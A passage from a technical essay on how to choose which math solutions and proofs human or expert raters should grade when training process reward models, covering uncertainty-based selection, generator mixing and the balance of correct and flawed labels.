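| A | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Ranked first (0.92), graded | Skips | Drops |
| B | 0.98, 0.90, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.030 | Wrong | Wrong | Ranked second (0.84), graded | Keeps | Allows |
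| C | 0.98, 0.70, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.080 | Right | Right | Discarded | Keeps | Drops |
| D | 0.98, 0.02, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.002 in the first two steps | Wrong | Wrong | Ranked third (0.01), not graded | Skips | Allows |
| E | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.012 | Right | Wrong | Discarded | Keeps | Allows |

Solution A could be the miscount in the ball-exchange problem. Every head of the PRM rates the faulty step as correct with high confidence, so A looks the same as a sound solution in the PRM's output. The error can be detected only from the final answer. The convincing wrong-answer rule therefore puts A at the top of its list, while ActPRM skips it.

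OpenAI's convincing wrong-answer rule discards Solution C because its final answer is right. ActPRM keeps it because the PRM is uncertain about the second step. ActPRM can therefore select some of the solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning that OpenAI's rule misses.

In D, the PRM gives the second step almost no chance of being correct. Its uncertainty about the third and fourth steps doesn't matter, because they come after the predicted error. Neither of the two rules that use PRM scores selects D for grading, but the problem filter might. ActPRM keeps E only because its heads' scores differ slightly. E has a mean of 0.98 on every step and a right answer, so it is probably sound, and grading it would do little to improve the PRM. A threshold of 0.005 is likely to let through many solutions like E.

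The difference over A is the most serious, because errors like it do the most damage in best-of-N. In its second experiment, ActPRM skipped about 499,000 solutions. If 2% of them contained an error that the PRM had missed, labellers would never see about 10,000 confident mistakes. A project with an answer key could reduce this loss by grading both the solutions that the PRM is unsure about and those in which it finds no error but the final answer is wrong. Duan and colleagues did not test this combination.

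### Why uncertainty sometimes fails to help

The main evidence against selecting by uncertainty comes from experiments by Gleave and Irving, who trained reward models on people's judgments about which of two summaries was better. They used each selection rule to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858 labelled ones, revealing only the labels of those chosen. To apply a rule, they repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the most informative of them. Choosing the comparison about which a single model was least confident did no better than random selection, and neither did choosing the one on which several models disagreed most.

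Gleave and Irving offer two explanations. First, people often disagree about which summary is better, so the least confident predictions tend to be for pairs on which people split almost evenly. Second, the models' uncertainty estimates were poor, since the correlation between the models' disagreement and their actual error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspect that the models were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained language model.

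Adding the spread between heads improved ActPRM's results, although by that argument it should do worse because its heads share the whole language model and differ only in their last layer. One likely reason is that judging whether a mathematical step is correct depends less on taste than judging the quality of a summary, so less of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Another is that one model supplied all the labels, which probably made them more consistent than labels from many people. If so, some of ActPRM's advantage might disappear with human raters.

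The analysis of noisy labels by Li and colleagues makes this concern more precise. Let *q* be the probability that an ideal PRM gives to a step, and suppose that each label has a probability *η* of being flipped by mistake. Once the PRM has learned what it can, the average squared size of the update from one label is proportional to

(1 − 4*η*) × *q* × (1 − *q*) + *η*

The first term is the signal that remains and the second is noise. If raters make no mistakes, a step at 0.5 gives 0.25 and a step at 0.98 gives about 0.02, so the uncertain step gives almost 13 times as much signal. If 10% of labels are wrong, noise makes up 40% of the update from the uncertain step and about 90% of the update from the confident one. The case for selecting uncertain steps therefore seems stronger when raters are careless.

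But this assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on all steps. They probably make most of their mistakes on difficult steps, where a PRM also tends to be unsure, and that would make the benefit smaller. The formula also applies only to a PRM whose probabilities are accurate, so it does not cover solution A, where the PRM is confident and wrong.

### Uncertainty in the generator

A project without a PRM can select solutions by the generator's uncertainty. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) did this for 3,500 problems from MATH in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*. Three language models each wrote 32 solutions to every problem. Han et al. used the answer key to sort each set of 32 into correct and incorrect solutions, then kept the two most uncertain correct ones and the six most uncertain incorrect ones. After they removed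 badly formatted solutions, about 40,000 remained.

They calculate a solution's uncertainty from the probabilities that the generator gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it wrote. If *z* is a token's probability divided by the sum of all the token probabilities in the solution, the uncertainty is the entropy

*u* = −Σ *z* × log *z*

Han and colleagues describe a high value as a sign of low confidence, but the formula as printed divides by the sum, which removes the overall level of confidence. A solution of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.99 gets log 100, or about 4.6, and so does a solution of 100 tokens at 0.5. A solution of 200 equally probable tokens gets 5.3. If their program follows the formula, the rule mostly selects long solutions, which may well be harder and contain more errors.

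The results are therefore difficult to interpret. A PRM trained on the selected solutions scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, on a scale of 0 to 100. A PRM trained on an equal number chosen for being unlike one another scored 36.7. Han and colleagues did not include a random selection of solutions, so it is unclear whether either rule beats chance. (One of their comparison sets has "random" in its name, but there they chose the position of the error at random, not the solutions.)

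No people graded these solutions either. The labelling program marked every step of a right-answer solution as correct, which is often false on hard problems. In wrong-answer solutions, it looked for the error by first checking the steps where the generator's uncertainty rose most sharply. It then had the generator finish the solution several times from the suspect step and compared the outcomes. On 1,500 solutions, this took 52% fewer checks than a binary search for the first error, and the PRMs trained on the two sets of labels scored nearly the same. The saving came from how the program located errors, not from the choice of solutions. Knowing where uncertainty rose would help a human rater less, because judging a late step usually means reading the earlier ones.

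### Choosing proofs for experts to grade

Proofs have no final answer, so neither the convincing wrong-answer rule nor the majority-vote filter applies to them directly. The experts who can grade proofs are also scarcer than the raters who can grade school problems. Projects that collect expert grades have divided up the experts' time in several ways, and in most of them the experts judge the whole proof instead of labelling each step.

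The simplest method is random sampling. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write and revise proofs for them. They sampled proofs at random across types of problem, and experts scored each whole proof as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it. Because a verifier can give the right score for an invented reason, experts also graded the quality of its written analyses.

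*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) selected problems by difficulty. Thirteen judges graded 5,062 whole proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect. The organisers chose competitions on which they expected models to succeed about half the time, and adjusted the order of grading every day. For example, when models succeeded on about 65% of problems from national competitions, they added more problems from international ones. In the end, 43% of the proofs were correct.

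This resembles the DeepMind filter, but it estimates difficulty from the experts' grades instead of an answer key. A verdict of correct or incorrect carries the most information, one bit, when both are equally likely, which is a reason to aim for half the proofs being correct. It carries only 0.47 bits when 90% of proofs are correct, but still 0.93 bits at 65%, so moving from 65% to 50% gained little by this measure. The move did add flawed proofs, which a model needs to learn to detect errors. Judges could also decline to grade proofs they found too complex or convoluted, so the corpus probably contains too few such proofs.

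Kong and colleagues came closest to applying active selection to human grading of proofs. They had a language model judge each proof several times and measured the entropy of its verdicts. With eight runs, the entropy is one bit if the verdicts split four to four, 0.54 bits if they split seven to one, and zero if they all agree. They removed problems whose proofs the model consistently accepted, as well as individual proofs that were trivial for it to judge. Experts then graded the remaining proofs in full, and about 2,000 of their annotations went into training a verifier.

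This method needs neither an answer key nor a PRM with several heads, since any model that gives varying verdicts will do. Like ActPRM, it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model accepts a flawed proof in all eight runs, the entropy is zero and no expert sees the proof. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model Kong and colleagues used, is prone to this kind of mistake. In their finished benchmark, it rejected only 30.7% of the flawed proofs for the right reasons. The selection had already removed proofs that the model judged the same way every time, so the benchmark may leave out its most consistent mistakes.

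That is a drawback for a test set, which should show how often a verifier fails. Pandit and colleagues avoided it by choosing solutions without using any model's score. They collected one solution from each of three models for each of 80 olympiad problems and removed only those with formatting defects or similar faults. Their specialists graded the remaining 200. The set therefore reflects how often the three models made errors and how subtle those errors were.

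### Sending undecided proofs to experts

In later rounds, Shao and colleagues replaced much of the expert grading with repeated runs of the verifier. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof. Further model runs then checked whether the problems reported in each analysis were real, and the majority decided. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the checks confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1.

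This leaves some proofs undecided. Suppose a proof gets a 0 only when three analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, but the checks confirm the fatal gap reported in only two. The proof can't get a 0, and it can't get a 1 because the gap seems real. The procedure allows a project to discard such a proof or send it to a human expert, who would score the whole proof.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely, so any undecided proofs must have been discarded. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but discarding the undecided proofs removes the ones that selection by uncertainty would choose first. The verifier then trains only on proofs that earlier versions could already settle with enough attempts. This can teach it to find errors in one attempt that used to take many, but not to find errors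 that every attempt missed.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that does the opposite and gives experts mainly solutions that are likely to be right. It removes invalid solutions while trying to lose as few valid ones as possible. One model run points out possible errors, and a separate run checks whether they are real. The system is meant to find valid results, for example among attempts at open conjectures, rather than to collect training data. But a flawed proof that passes the filter is one the verifier has wrongly accepted, much as the PRM accepted solution A. An expert who rejects that proof produces the kind of label that OpenAI's rule was designed to obtain, without needing an answer key. The expert time needed for each such label depends on how many of the remaining proofs are sound, since labeling a sound proof that the verifier already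 accepts adds little to its training.

A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can also replace the answer key. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary prose and the formal language Lean. Lean checked the formal steps in order, and the first one to fail marked the corresponding prose step and every later step as incorrect. The model never saw Lean's output while writing, so the errors were its own rather than planted. A second model then looked for failures due only to the formal language, and the researchers repaired or removed them. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs, with no human grading.

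They trained two copies of a small model in the same way, one on Lean's labels and one on PRM800K. The copy trained on Lean's labels did better on four of five benchmarks, including the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, where it scored 72.8 against 63.1. It did worse on ProcessBench, scoring 74.9 against 83.0. Most ProcessBench problems have short final answers, like those in PRM800K. For proofs, automatic labels on the right kind of material can be more useful than human labels on a different kind.

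The labels are far from perfect. When another model audited steps that Lean had marked as mathematical errors, it judged 13 of 30 in each of the two largest categories to be sound. Most of these were correct steps whose formal versions had failed for technical reasons. The method also needs a formal statement of each theorem, which many problems lack.

Because of these false alarms, a project could have a small number of experts check the proofs that Lean rejects but the current PRM rates highly. This would be OpenAI's rule with Lean in place of the answer key. As with an unreliable answer checker, many of the highest-rated proofs would turn out to be correct, but here the experts' work would not be wasted, because those proofs would otherwise enter the training data with sound steps marked as wrong.

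## Taking solutions from one generator or from several

Lightman and colleagues had OpenAI's raters grade solutions from a single model to get the most out of limited rater time. They also kept this generator fixed while the PRM changed over the ten generations of data collection.

With a single generator, every label concerns that model's mistakes and the way it writes solutions. If OpenAI had divided its 75,000 solutions evenly among twelve generators, raters would have seen about 6,250 from each. The labels would have covered more kinds of error and more styles of writing, with fewer examples of each. Mixing generators is easier when the labels come from a model instead of human raters, and Duan and colleagues drew ActPRM's pool from two.

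The choice depends mostly on which models' solutions the PRM will score after training. If a team wants to pick the best answers from one known model, it has little reason to pay for labels on another model's mistakes. It has more reason to mix solutions from several generators if it plans to publish its PRM or expects to replace its generator within the year.

### When mixing pays

Suppose a project has 1,000 labels and two generators, A and B. Suppose also that, for a PRM that scores A's solutions, a label on one of B's solutions is worth a fraction *t* of a label on one of A's, and vice versa. If all the labels go to A's solutions, the PRM has the equivalent of 1,000 labels for A and 1,000 × *t* for B. An even split gives it 500 × (1 + *t*) for each. If *t* is 0.3, labeling only A's solutions gives 1,000 for A and 300 for B, while an even split gives 650 for each.

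Let *q* be the share of B's solutions among those the PRM will score in use. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of labels, the even split is better only when *q* is above one half, whatever the value of *t*. But reward models usually gain less from each additional label. If every doubling of the labels adds the same benefit, the even split is better when

*q* > log((1 + *t*) / 2) / log *t*

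The threshold is 36% when *t* is 0.3 and 47% when *t* is 0.8, so mixing makes sense at a lower share of outside use when labels transfer badly. But A also loses more from mixing when labels transfer badly: the equivalent of 350 labels when *t* is 0.3, compared with 100 when it is 0.8.

Nobody has measured *t* for human step labels. The available evidence comes from PRMs trained on one model's solutions and then used on another's.

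### PRM800K on other models' solutions

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a PRM on PRM800K, which contains OpenAI's labels, and used it to score solutions from PaLM 2, a Google model. They found the data largely ineffective because even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's mistakes. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K differed too much from PaLM 2's, but they gave no figures and did not test this explanation.

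They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions. To label each step, they had the generator repeatedly finish the solution from that step and used the share of these rollouts that reached the right answer. The new PRM worked well enough for the rest of their experiments. But they had changed the source of the labels as well as the source of the solutions, so we can't tell which had caused the trouble.

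OpenAI had already used its PRM on a second generator, with better results. To compare training methods cheaply, Lightman and colleagues had the large PRM label solutions from a small model pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Small reward models trained on these step labels clearly outperformed ones trained on final-answer checks. This was an easy case of transfer, however, because the two generators were similar in design and OpenAI had trained both on the same mathematical text.

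*ProcessBench* is a harder test. Its solutions come from twelve open models in the Qwen and LLaMA families, none related to GPT-4. Its developers fine-tuned a Qwen mathematics model on PRM800K, and the resulting PRM found errors better than existing open PRMs. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) lists scores of 26.6 to 42.1, on a scale of 0 to 100, for five open PRMs that other developers trained on automatic labels. Duan and colleagues got 57.5 with PRM800K.

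GPT-4's solutions can therefore produce a PRM that works on other models' solutions, at least on average. Several differences could explain why PaLM 2 fared worse, including the PRM's base model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, note that a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model and trained on PRM800K generalises better than PRMs built on Mistral or Llama. A base model that is already good at mathematics probably needs fewer examples of each style of solution.

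The tests also differ, because ProcessBench measures how often a PRM finds the first error in a fixed set of solutions, while best-of-N tends to select solutions that the PRM overrates. A PRM that misjudges one unfamiliar style of argument could do reasonably well on ProcessBench and badly on best-of-N.

*ProcessBench* also used a language model to redivide all the solutions into steps of similar scope, because some generators had put a break after almost every line and others had written long paragraphs. This made the raters' task more consistent, but it also removed a difference between generators that a PRM would encounter in use.

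### One reward model on three generators

Two open PRMs from the RLHFlow project come close to isolating the effect of the generator. According to Liu and colleagues, both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was trained on solutions from a Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics, and the other on solutions from DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, tested both PRMs on 500 MATH problems with three generators. They also trained several PRMs without step labels. In their method, a language model is trained on whole solutions marked by whether they reached the right answer. A step's score then depends on how much more probable the step is under that model than under a reference copy without this training. All of these PRMs were trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and started from the same model. The table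 includes two of them, one trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions and the other on unpaired solutions. It gives the percentage of problems solved by taking the highest-scored of 64 solutions.

| Reward model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| RLHFlow, trained on Mistral solutions | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 |
| RLHFlow, trained on DeepSeek solutions | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 |
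| Yuan and colleagues, paired training | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Yuan and colleagues, unpaired training | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 |

The PRM trained on Mistral solutions is five points ahead when the generator is a Mistral model and about five points behind when it is Llama-3.1-8B. On the 70B model it trails by 1.8 points, which is nine problems and could easily be chance. The two PRMs score almost the same on ProcessBench, at 28.4 and 26.6. Averaged over all three generators and three sample sizes, they tie at 49.1%, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the choice of generator made no difference.

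More samples widened the gap on Llama-3.1-8B. As N increased from 4 to 64, the PRM trained on DeepSeek solutions rose from 54.4% to 55.8%, while the one trained on Mistral solutions fell from 51.8% to 50.6%. The second PRM's drop amounts to only six problems, but a decline is expected if it overrates some of Llama's wrong solutions.

Part of the difference may come from length. Liu and colleagues found that the DeepSeek solutions in the training data averaged 333 tokens and the Mistral ones 237. When the two PRMs guided a search step by step, the one trained on DeepSeek solutions led to outputs nearly twice as long. In one example with Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM trained on Mistral solutions gave high scores to short solutions that ended in wrong answers. So a PRM may learn what its generator's good solutions look like, as well as which steps are correct.

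However, the last two rows of the table show that not every gap comes from the generator. Yuan and colleagues trained both PRMs on the same model's solutions and changed only the training method, yet the two are ten points apart on Mistral-7B. Most comparisons between published PRMs don't separate the effect of the generator from the effects of the training method, the base model and the source of the labels.

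For example, the Qwen team's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the PRMs trained on PRM800K. It was trained on solutions from Qwen models, which also generated many of the benchmark's solutions. But Han and colleagues report that it was trained on 1.8 million examples, compared with 264,000 for the version the Qwen team trained on PRM800K. Its labels also came from a different source, a combination of rollouts and a language model's verdicts, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025).

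### Separating the generator from the labels

The closest thing to a controlled test uses problems that combine text and images. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions for *PRM-BAS* from two related generators, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained one PRM on each set of solutions and a third on both, and used all three to guide Qwen2-VL-7B as it wrote solutions.

Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 53.8% on four benchmarks without a PRM, 62.3% with the PRM trained on its own solutions, and 61.1% with the one trained on the other model's. The second PRM produced about 86% of the first one's gain. This does not mean that each label was worth 86% as much, because gains flatten as data accumulate. The PRM trained on both sets reached 62.4%, so adding the second generator's solutions to the first's made almost no difference. A project with a fixed number of rater hours would have to grade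 fewer solutions from the generator it cares about to make room for a second generator's.

The two generators belong to the same family, which limits how different their solutions can be. Hu and colleagues also tried the PRM trained on both sets with four generators that had not contributed training data. Two were smaller Qwen models, and two were from another family, InternVL2.

| Generator | Without the PRM | With the PRM | Gain |
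|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-2B | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |

The first two generators start from almost the same accuracy, and so do the last two. In each pair the Qwen model gains considerably more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to InternVL's output style, which the PRM had not been trained on. A step in this project was always a block of 30 tokens, so differences in how the models divide their solutions into steps cannot explain the gap.

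Some of the poor transfer in this experiment may also come from the use of rollout labels. Suppose a solution has reached a correct but awkward equation, from which Qwen finishes successfully 80% of the time and InternVL 30% of the time. A PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts learns to score the step at 0.8, which is the wrong estimate for InternVL. A human rater would mark the step as correct, which is true for both models. Human labels might therefore transfer better than these results suggest.

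Hu and colleagues started their PRM from Qwen2-VL-7B, which was also one of the generators, so its training may have given it an advantage on Qwen's solutions. They conclude that a project should collect solutions from the model it intends to use. They did not try to make the PRM more general by adding generators, because the aim is usually to improve one model.

Yuan and colleagues tested a mixture of the same total size by replacing four of the eight solutions to each training problem with solutions from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been instruction-tuned. The average over the three generators and three sample sizes fell from 50.4% to 49.9%. Results improved slightly for the 70B model and got worse for Mistral. But the experiment provides little evidence about human step labels on solutions from unrelated models, because the base version is closely related to the original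 generator and these PRMs learned only from final answers.

These results support OpenAI's choice for a project with one known generator. The case for mixing generators is stronger when the PRM must work across model families, where the losses are larger. No one has compared the two options with the same number of human labels.

### How test sets choose their solutions

A test set needs solutions from several generators, even if the training set does not, because people use it to compare PRMs trained on different models' solutions. A single generator would favour whichever PRM had trained on similar solutions. For example, the RLHFlow PRM trained on Mistral solutions would look clearly better than its counterpart if Mistral-7B were the only generator, and clearly worse if Llama-3.1-8B were.

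Dividing solutions among several generators is also less of a problem in a test set than in a training set. A PRM may need many examples of an error to recognise it reliably, while a test only needs enough solutions from each generator to estimate a score. If the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench were divided evenly among its twelve generators, each would contribute about 283, enough to estimate an accuracy near 50% with a standard error of about three percentage points.

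If solutions are drawn at random from a mixture of generators, a PRM could learn to recognise a generator's style instead of checking the mathematics. Suppose a weak generator solves 20% of the problems and a strong one 90%, and each writes 100 solutions. The weak generator then accounts for 80 of the 90 wrong solutions, and the strong one for 90 of the 110 right ones. A PRM that only recognised the strong generator's style could classify 85% of the solutions correctly.

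*ProcessBench* guarded against this by sampling equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions and by not drawing too heavily on the weakest or strongest models. It took 200 of each kind for the grade-school problems and 500 of each for the three harder sets. Between three and five experts then looked for the first error in each solution. *ProcessBench* discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, so it probably contains too few ambiguous steps.

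Pandit and colleagues chose stronger generators for Hard2Verify, their olympiad-level set. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the leading models in 2025. The team wanted mistakes that such models make naturally, so they did not edit errors into correct solutions. They also did not try to balance right and wrong solutions. Experts marked 58% of the 1,860 steps as correct, but only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

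Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task here. The PRM may have transferred poorly to stronger generators, but the problems are also harder, most of them ask for proofs, and the experts rejected any step that lacked sufficient justification. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general model not trained as a PRM, fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. A mismatch between the test solutions and a PRM's training data cannot explain that drop, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the problems and the grading standard.

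A comparison within the benchmark is more informative about the generators, because all three attempted the same problems. All three verifier models caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch. The samples are small, and removing defective solutions left the generators with slightly different sets of problems, but a larger study found the same pattern.

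### When the generator changes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to problems, including 2,347 in mathematics. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger generator. In their wrong solutions, weak generators often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The judges were general models following a prompt, so the results may not apply exactly to PRMs.

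This matters to any project that improves or replaces its generator after raters have finished. The new generator may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain are likely to be harder for the old PRM to detect. Suppose the old generator is right 50% of the time and the new one 80%, and the PRM accepts every right solution. If the PRM also accepts 32% of the old generator's wrong solutions, 76% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it accepts 83% of the new generator's wrong solutions, 83% of the solutions it accepts are right, barely more than the 80% the generator gets right without it.

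Zhou and colleagues observed a similar effect with real models. On a set of fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

The human labels themselves do not become false when the generator changes. A miscount that a rater marked as wrong in 2023 is still wrong. The labels become less relevant, because they no longer match the mixture of errors that the PRM has to detect. Suppose 60% of the old generator's mistakes were arithmetic slips and 40% were miscounts, while the new generator's are 10% slips and 90% miscounts. To match the new mixture, a project could give each label on a slip a weight *w* of 1/6 and each label on a miscount a weight of 2.25. A standard formula for the effective number of labels is

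(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

For 1,000 old labels this gives about 490, so the project has lost roughly half their value. Reweighting also cannot help with a kind of mistake that the old generator never made. (An older PRM chose which solutions raters saw, and that choice can become outdated too.)

Reinforcement learning continuously changes the generator, and the PRM's own scores may be driving the change. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic, a model that predicts during training how much reward an unfinished solution will earn. One kind outputs a number directly, as a typical PRM does, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The direct critic got worse as the generator moved away from its starting point, while the reasoning critic remained reliable. On competition problems harder than those in training, the reasoning critic had less than half the direct critic's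 squared error. Critics predict success and don't judge individual steps, so this is only indirect evidence about PRMs.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing a reward model with several generators and sample sizes if it will be used for best-of-N. If the PRM will supply rewards for training, the survey recommends testing it again after the generator has trained on its scores. A project with raters could also have them grade a small random sample of solutions from each new version of the generator. If the PRM misses a larger share of the errors than before, the old labels are no longer enough, and it is worth paying for a new round of selection.

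That new round could include solutions from both versions, but ranking them together would favour the stronger one. Given 100 wrong solutions from each of the two generators it judged, Qwen2.5-72B would accept 32 from the weaker generator and 83 from the stronger one. A rule that sends raters the accepted solutions would therefore take 72% of them from the stronger generator, even though the pool was evenly divided. This may suit the project, since those errors are harder to detect. If the PRM needs to work on solutions from both generators, the project should set a quota for each.

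### Long reasoning traces

The largest change in generators since 2023 has been the spread of reasoning models, which write a trace of intermediate work before they answer. These traces include mistakes, corrections and new attempts, and are much longer than the solutions in PRM800K.

The first-error rule fits these traces poorly. Suppose a model makes a sign error at step 12, corrects it at step 20 and reaches the right answer at step 60. A rater who follows the rule stops at step 12 and never sees the correction. The PRM correctly learns that the trace went wrong there but gets no example of a successful repair. Hu and colleagues cite such recoveries as a reason for training their PRM to predict eventual success instead of the correctness of each step.

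The product score's slight bias towards short solutions also becomes large at this length. If the PRM rates each step of a 200-step trace at 0.99, the trace scores only 0.13.

Some developers have built PRMs specifically for this kind of output. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes one that scores long traces and can select them as training data or supply rewards. Its 7B version scored 28.7 at finding the first error in the proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, compared with 32.5 for the Qwen PRM of the same size. Those proofs were finished write-ups, not traces, so the result does not show how well ReasonFlux-PRM handles traces.

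A project that uses a reasoning model can avoid much of the difficulty by having raters grade the final write-up. Pandit and colleagues did this by prompting each model for a stepwise proof like one a competitor would submit. The rater then has far less to read, and the first-error rule applies again because a finished proof should contain no abandoned attempts. These labels suit a PRM that chooses among finished solutions. They would be less useful for a PRM that guides the model as it reasons, which must distinguish harmless false starts from errors the model will not correct.

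## The balance of correct and flawed solutions and steps

Whatever rule a project uses to select solutions, it also has to decide how many correct ones its raters should see. The solution balance is the share of graded solutions that end in the right answer, and the step balance is the share of step labels that are positive. A dataset can contain mostly wrong solutions but mostly correct steps, as PRM800K does.

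### The two balances in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues give both balances for each phase of data collection.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

From phase 1 to phase 2, the share of correct solutions fell by 72 percentage points, while the share of correct steps rose by more than 15.

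In phase 1, raters steered most solutions to the right answer by rejecting faulty alternatives at each step, and every rejection added a negative label. The combined figures imply that phase 1 supplied only about 1.4% of the solutions, or roughly 1,000. It also supplied about 40,000 labels, so these solutions averaged around 40 labels each, compared with about ten in phase 2.

In phase 2, OpenAI selected solutions with wrong answers, and raters stopped at the first mistake. A solution with its first mistake at step seven therefore supplies six labels for acceptable steps and one negative label. Half the labels would be negative only if the first mistake came at step two on average.

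In a simple model, the balance of correct and flawed solutions has little effect on the balance of correct and flawed steps. Suppose solutions have 20 steps, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong if the steps before it are right, and raters stop at the first wrong step. Only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the solutions are correct. If raters grade a random sample, 90% of their labels are positive. If they grade only the wrong solutions, they mark an average of 7.2 steps in each, and 86% of the labels are still positive.

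### What neutral labels do to the averages

OpenAI does not explain whether its percentages count neutral steps as correct, so the 73.1% figure alone is not enough to work out how many errors PRM800K contains. The released data label neutral steps separately from positive and negative ones.

Counting neutral steps as correct can greatly change the share of correct steps. In the common-factor record described earlier, the rater labeled five steps neutral and two negative, so the share is 71% if neutral steps count as correct and zero if they don't.

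*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRM800K's labels are 76% positive, 12% neutral and 12% negative. OpenAI's figure of 73.1% correct steps probably excludes neutral steps, since including them should bring it near 88%. If the other 26.9% of labels were all errors, raters would have marked about 215,000 negative labels, or 3.3 for each solution with a wrong answer. The 12% figure gives about 96,000, or 1.5 for each. The lower estimate is more plausible under the first-error rule, since a rater marks one first mistake and sometimes a few alternatives to it.

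When scoring solutions, OpenAI counted neutral steps as correct. Counting them as wrong changed best-of-N accuracy by less than one percentage point. The choice therefore matters more for describing the dataset than for using the PRM.

### Balancing solutions can unbalance steps

A dataset for visual reasoning has a similar composition. In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini judge each step of about 290,000 solutions and discarded everything after the first error. 23% of the solutions were correct throughout, but 83% of the 1.32 million remaining steps were correct. Each flawed solution kept only one incorrect step, so the number of flawed solutions (about 223,000) is close to the number of incorrect steps (about 220,000).

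Ong and colleagues also built a version with equal numbers of correct and flawed solutions to study the effect of imbalance. Balancing the solutions makes the steps less balanced. If solutions still average 4.55 steps and half of them have one wrong step, about 11% of the steps are wrong, down from 17%.

The balanced version is also smaller and has a different mix of problems. It can contain only about 133,000 solutions, because the original has about 67,000 correct ones. To reach equal numbers, the team removed flawed solutions to puzzles from RAVEN, a collection of abstract reasoning problems. By the published counts, this reduces RAVEN's share of the data from 69% to about 32%. Either difference could make a PRM trained on the balanced version do better or worse.

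### Why a PRM needs some correct solutions

A PRM trained only on flawed solutions can learn that every solution contains a mistake, even if it looks polished. Although flawed solutions supply many positive labels, a project therefore still needs some correct ones.

For example, suppose every solution has ten steps, and the first mistake in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any step. If all the graded solutions are wrong and a solution's first nine steps are right, its tenth must be wrong. The PRM can learn this pattern without checking any mathematics. The table gives the chance that a step is wrong if all the earlier ones are right, for three different proportions of correct solutions among those graded.

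| Step | No correct solutions | 14.2% correct | 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 17% | 13% | 6% |
| 8 | 33% | 21% | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 9% |

A PRM's scores also depend on the content of the steps, so they would not simply reproduce these numbers. But when the content doesn't make clear to the PRM whether a step is right, the step's position helps predict its label in the training data. Relying on position is misleading in best-of-N, where many candidates may be correct. Including even a small share of correct solutions helps, because it lowers the figure for the last step from 100% to 38%.

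Correct solutions also show the PRM what a successful ending looks like. In a set of wrong-answer solutions, a rater never gives a positive label to a line that states the right answer, apart from cases where the answer checker made a mistake. The correct solutions should be ones that the current PRM rates highly, because otherwise it could learn that polished solutions are wrong and clumsy ones right. (In a later small-scale test, OpenAI reserved 20% of the places for the most convincing solutions that remained, whatever their answers.)

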